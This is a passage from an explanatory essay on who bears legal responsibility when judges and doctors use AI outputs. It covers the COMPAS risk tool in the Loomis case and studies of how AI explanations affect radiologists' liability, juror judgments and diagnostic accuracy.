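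This small study used invented cases and presented the explanations in only one way, so a different presentation might work better. The judges' descriptions of their own habits are just as relevant to *Loomis*. Some said they paid little attention to the scores but also described deferring to the recommendation in certain cases. One believed that judges had been asked to follow the PSA, although the training had told them that the final decision was theirs. If judges can be this unsure about how they use scores in general, a judge's memory of how a score affected one defendant's sentence may also be unreliable.

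### Who answers for the sentence?

American judges are immune from claims for damages over their decisions in court, so a defendant who proves that a judge misused a score may get a new hearing but not compensation from the judge. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, can reply that it only supplied information. The finding in *Loomis* that the score did not change the sentence protects both of them, because a defendant then has no ground for a new sentence and no harm to blame on the developer. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, presents the ruling as confirmation that Wisconsin can keep using the tool.

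A developer can be held to the accuracy it advertises even if it keeps its formula secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report but not how COMPAS weighed them, so he couldn't explain his own score. But anyone with the scores and later arrest records can test how well the tool predicts without seeing the formula, as ProPublica did.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections has the weakest excuse. It chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of how well the tool worked on people in Wisconsin. It gave sentencing judges reports that contained a score and a warning not to use that score to decide whether to send someone to prison. All of this was public, and the department could have acted differently at each point. Legislators may share the responsibility in other states. Kentucky law, for example, required sentencing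 judges in 2016 to consider a risk assessment.

In Wisconsin, *Loomis* requires any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about race. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to go further and discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses whenever they consider a score. That would be difficult with COMPAS. She noted that "few answers were available" when the court asked the lawyers how it worked, and that the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about it.

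A state could avoid much of this by using a simpler tool. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which readable models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as black-box models did, and some were short enough for a judge to memorise. With a tool like that, Rodríguez could have calculated how much the disputed answer affected his score.

To test whether a score changed a decision, a court could have the judge write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, and then explain any change. The test would be imperfect because some judges would stick to their first answer out of pride and others would guess the score from the file. But it would have given Loomis a record, made before the judge had a sentence to defend, of what the judge intended without COMPAS.

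## In medicine, does an explanation protect the doctor or expose them?

Doctors who see an AI system's advice are in much the same position as judges who see a risk score, except that patients can sue doctors. If something goes wrong, the doctor's lawyer can argue that the explanation on the screen gave the doctor a good reason for the decision, and the patient's lawyer can argue that it was a warning.

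### From a flagged scan to a death

In another invented case, a man has a chest X-ray at a hospital that uses AI to help read scans. The system flags a shadow on his left lung as possible cancer. It displays a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output, and a sentence about the shadow's irregular edge. The radiologist decides the shadow is an old scar and reports the scan as normal. A year later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread, and the man dies.

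To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, his family has to prove every link in a chain:

| Link | What the family has to prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The system flagged the shadow that day | A log that records the software version |
| Explanation | The radiologist could see the heat map and the sentence before reporting | A record of what the screen displayed, and when |
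| Decision | A reasonably careful radiologist would have ordered more tests | Other radiologists' opinions |
| Treatment | The tests would have found the cancer, and he would have had treatment sooner | The first scan and his medical history |
| Injury | Earlier treatment would probably have saved him | Survival figures for similar patients |

The explanation matters most for the radiologist's decision, because the heat map and the sentence showed where to look and what to look for. A flag alone would have shown only that the system found something suspicious.

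The explanation can't help the family prove that earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Suppose that 45 of every 100 patients like him survive if treatment starts after the first scan, and 15 survive if it starts a year later. If early treatment never kills anyone whom late treatment would have saved, 30 of the 85 who die after late treatment would have lived with early treatment. The chance that the delay killed him is therefore 30/85, or 35%. The usual standard of proof requires more than 50%, so his family loses, however careless the radiologist was. With survival figures of 80 and 40, the chance would be 40/60, or 67%, and they could win.

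Some legal systems make it easier for the family to win. According to *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025), France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for the lost chance of recovery itself, which in this case is 30 percentage points. German law presumes causation if the doctor made a gross error that was likely to cause the injury. A radiologist who ignored a clear, well-explained warning might find it harder to argue that the error was not gross, so in Germany the explanation could indirectly help the family establish causation too.

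If the AI had also missed the shadow and the family sued its manufacturer, they would have to show that a correct output would have changed the radiologist's report. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer detection, suggests that it often would. Radiologists working without AI had a false negative rate of 2.7%. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the set-up. If a wrong all-clear never helps a radiologist spot a cancer, it caused at least 18.0 of every 20.7 misses, or 87%. But these radiologists had a false positive rate of 51.4% without AI. They were probably more suspicious than they would be at work, where they might have missed more cancers even without AI.

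### What jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

A US jury usually decides whether a doctor took reasonable care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. In different versions, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

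Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. A higher rating means less risk of liability:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
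|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose. Three years later, this 1.22-point difference had shrunk to 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication. The pattern is similar, but the AI's advice seems to have mattered much less.

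Radiologists who miss something the AI caught may be in a worse position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist failed to spot bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what they read about the AI:

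| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors can reasonably treat the AI's detection of the bleed as some evidence that it was visible. But they also need to know how often the system raises false alarms. If nine in ten of its flags are false, a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of them and will sometimes dismiss a true one. An explanation of one flag doesn't include the false alarm rate, so the system's error rates may be more useful to a radiologist's lawyer than its heat map.

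Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake was the same, but the independent first reading seems to have made it look more like an honest disagreement. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether two readings would also help the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

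None of these juror experiments varied the explanation the doctor saw. I suspect a stored heat map would hurt a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag, because it would point out the abnormality to jurors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

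### What doctors expect from the law

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten doctors for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025). They showed each doctor a mock-up of a patient record with an AI drug recommendation and an explanation, and asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make. They avoided asking directly about the law, but the doctors raised legal worries.

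All ten feared that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking. One imagined treating a patient for acid reflux on its advice and missing a heart attack. Most described disregarding the AI altogether if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. One said a doctor could ignore the system, "no harm no foul", if it offered three horrible options.

The juror experiments suggest that this is bad legal advice. Ignoring the AI doesn't hurt the doctor's legal position if the doctor is right, but jurors tend to hold the disagreement against a doctor who is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that this pushes radiologists to agree with the AI, and that patients then have unnecessary follow-up tests. Doctors may therefore ignore good advice from the AI because they misjudge the legal risk, or follow bad advice because they understand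 it.

One doctor in the interviews worried about having to record why they had rejected a recommendation. If the reason was that it didn't match the guidelines, a lawyer could ask which guidelines and how well the doctor knew them. The worry is realistic, since doctors' notes can become evidence in a malpractice case (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025, *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*). But according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. If those findings are going to stay on file, it's probably safer for the doctor's reasons for disagreeing to be there too.

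Nine of the ten said they would start with the patient's information and look at the AI's recommendation last. Ten people are too few to show how common this approach is, but it resembles the two-reading arrangement that jurors judged less harshly.

### A model of who pays when the AI explains itself

Wei and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to argue that explanations shift liability from the manufacturer to the doctor. In the model, a doctor receives a diagnosis from an AI system and chooses whether to accept it. The doctor wants to minimise expected liability, and *L* is the cost of being fully liable for one mistake.

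An "Oracle" is a system that gives no explanations. A doctor who agrees with it when it is wrong shares the liability with the manufacturer, or may escape it entirely. A doctor who disagrees when it is right bears all of it. Suppose the system is right for 70 of every 100 patients, the liability for each harmed patient is *L*, and a doctor who agrees with a wrong output pays half. Always agreeing costs the doctor 30 × ½*L* = 15*L*, while always disagreeing costs 70*L*. At that half share, always agreeing is cheaper with any system that is right more than a third of the time, including some that would harm most patients.

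An "AI Colleague" explains its diagnosis as well as a human colleague would. The doctor is now fully liable for every mistake, because the explanation should have revealed whether the AI was right. Always agreeing therefore costs the doctor 30*L*. The benefit of checking each output instead depends on three numbers between 0 and 1: the system's accuracy *p*, its explainability *E* and the doctor's diligence *k*.

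- The doctor catches a share *k* × *p* × *E* of the AI's errors.
- The doctor wrongly rejects a share (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p* × *E*) of its correct outputs.

With full explainability and a diligence of 0.8, the doctor catches 56% of the 30 errors, which leaves 13.2 uncaught. The doctor also wrongly rejects 6% of the 70 correct outputs, which adds 4.2 mistakes, for a total of 17.4 per 100 patients.

| System and what the doctor does | Patients harmed | Cost to the doctor |
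|---|---|---|
| No explanation, always agrees | 30 | 15*L* |
| Full explanation, always agrees | 30 | 30*L* |
| Full explanation, checks every output | 17.4 | 17.4*L* |

Wei and colleagues' main result is that good explanations make it worthwhile for doctors to think for themselves. When the AI is fully explainable, doctors with a diligence above 0.5 are better off checking its output than always agreeing with it. At half that level of explainability, the threshold rises to about 0.81. Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when they certify diagnostic systems.

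The table also shows that, although the explanation saves 12.6 patients from harm, the careful doctor pays slightly more than one who blindly agrees with an Oracle. A doctor who cared only about liability would therefore prefer the opaque system. The manufacturer's share falls from 15*L* to nothing, which Wei and colleagues recognise gives manufacturers a reason to provide explanations.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The formula for catching errors implies that even the best doctor would never notice a mistake without an explanation, although a radiologist can always look at the scan. The model also assumes that better explanations help doctors catch more errors, and researchers have tested that assumption.

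### Do explanations help doctors notice that the AI is wrong?

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the opposite. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose a drug in each of 15 cases. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either with or without its medical reasoning. The advice was right 73% of the time. The reasoning raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

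The likely cause is that the model explained wrong advice as fluently as correct advice. Explanations of wrong advice raised the students' confidence by 4.6 points. When the advice was wrong, students who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, at 12.4 points. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when students were told how likely the advice was to be correct (6.6 points instead of 3.1).

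Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The doctors saw the AI's prediction alone, or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. But without AI, the doctors' first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong prediction could not lower their accuracy much. A comparison with medical students who did the same task is better evidence that experience helps, because more of the students than of the doctors got a case right only when the AI did.

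Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with the AI's prediction alone, but its advantage over written explanations could be due to chance.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results when they compared different kinds of explanation from a language model in radiology cases. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. This format may have worked better because doctors can check each step against the scan.

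But average accuracy can rise without doctors catching more errors. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations made the students worse at dealing with wrong advice but still raised their average accuracy by 3.3 points, because the advice was usually right. This matters in court because patients sue over the cases that went wrong. If a doctor followed bad advice, the explanation may well have made the error harder to notice. A court that reasons "the explanation was there, so the doctor should have known" would be relying on the same assumption as Wei and colleagues' model.

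The assumption is more likely to hold when the doctor rejected advice that was right. The explanation pointed to real evidence, and the patient's lawyer can fairly ask why the doctor dismissed it. The explanation also gives the doctor something specific to answer. The radiologist in the lung case could have written that the shadow's edge looked irregular but the shadow hadn't changed since a scan five years earlier. If true, that note would be a much better defence than just closing the alert. So explanations probably protect doctors who can give a sound medical reason for disagreeing, and expose those who can't.

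Jurors may also be easier to persuade than doctors. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and a prediction with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. Lawyers on either side could exploit this, so a judge would be wise to let jurors hear from a human expert before they read the AI's account.

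### What the hospital and the manufacturer answer for

An explanation on the radiologist's screen draws attention to the radiologist, but other people decided how it got there. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) describes a framework from the surgical society SAGES that distinguishes between risks that come from the AI system, the clinician who uses it and the way an institution deploys it.

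The hospital decides whether radiologists see the AI's answer before or after their own reading, how long they have for each scan and whether anyone tells them the system's error rates. These choices affect how often doctors make mistakes and how jurors judge those doctors. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first to save time has contributed to its doctors' over-reliance and should share the responsibility. Wei and colleagues note that hospitals usually face claims under contract law, which typically presumes fault, so the hospital must prove that it took care.

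In Europe, the manufacturer's liability usually depends on whether its product was unsafe. Wei and colleagues point out that lawyers could dispute whether a system that misses a lesion is unsafe or merely performs poorly. They think the manufacturer's responsibility is clearer when an explanation misrepresents how the system produced its output. If the heat map had highlighted the man's collarbone when the shadow had caused the output, even a careful radiologist might have dismissed a correct warning.

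Regulators have mostly asked for more explanation. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and Khanna and colleagues cite American and Chinese requirements with a similar aim. They consider a universal requirement wasteful and estimate that giving explanations mainly to less competent doctors would be worth 43% more, though the estimate extrapolates from one group of students to 500 million diagnoses a year. Targeting explanations this way would also leave the hospital with an awkward record showing that it had classified a doctor as less competent and still let them make the diagnosis.

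There is less agreement about who should be legally responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review focused mainly on the United States, found that the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors are all still under-specified. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have no duty to rely on AI unless their institution has endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgement.

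An ophthalmology article cited by Mansi and Riedl argues, in agreement with a 2019 statement by the American Medical Association, that doctors shouldn't bear full liability when they use an autonomous AI for a diagnosis they aren't comfortable making themselves. The liability would shift to the AI's creator. This seems fair even if the AI's output comes with an explanation, because a doctor needs some expertise to judge the explanation. The primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' study were right about one time in nine without help, so many of them probably couldn't have told whether a paragraph about a rash was correct.
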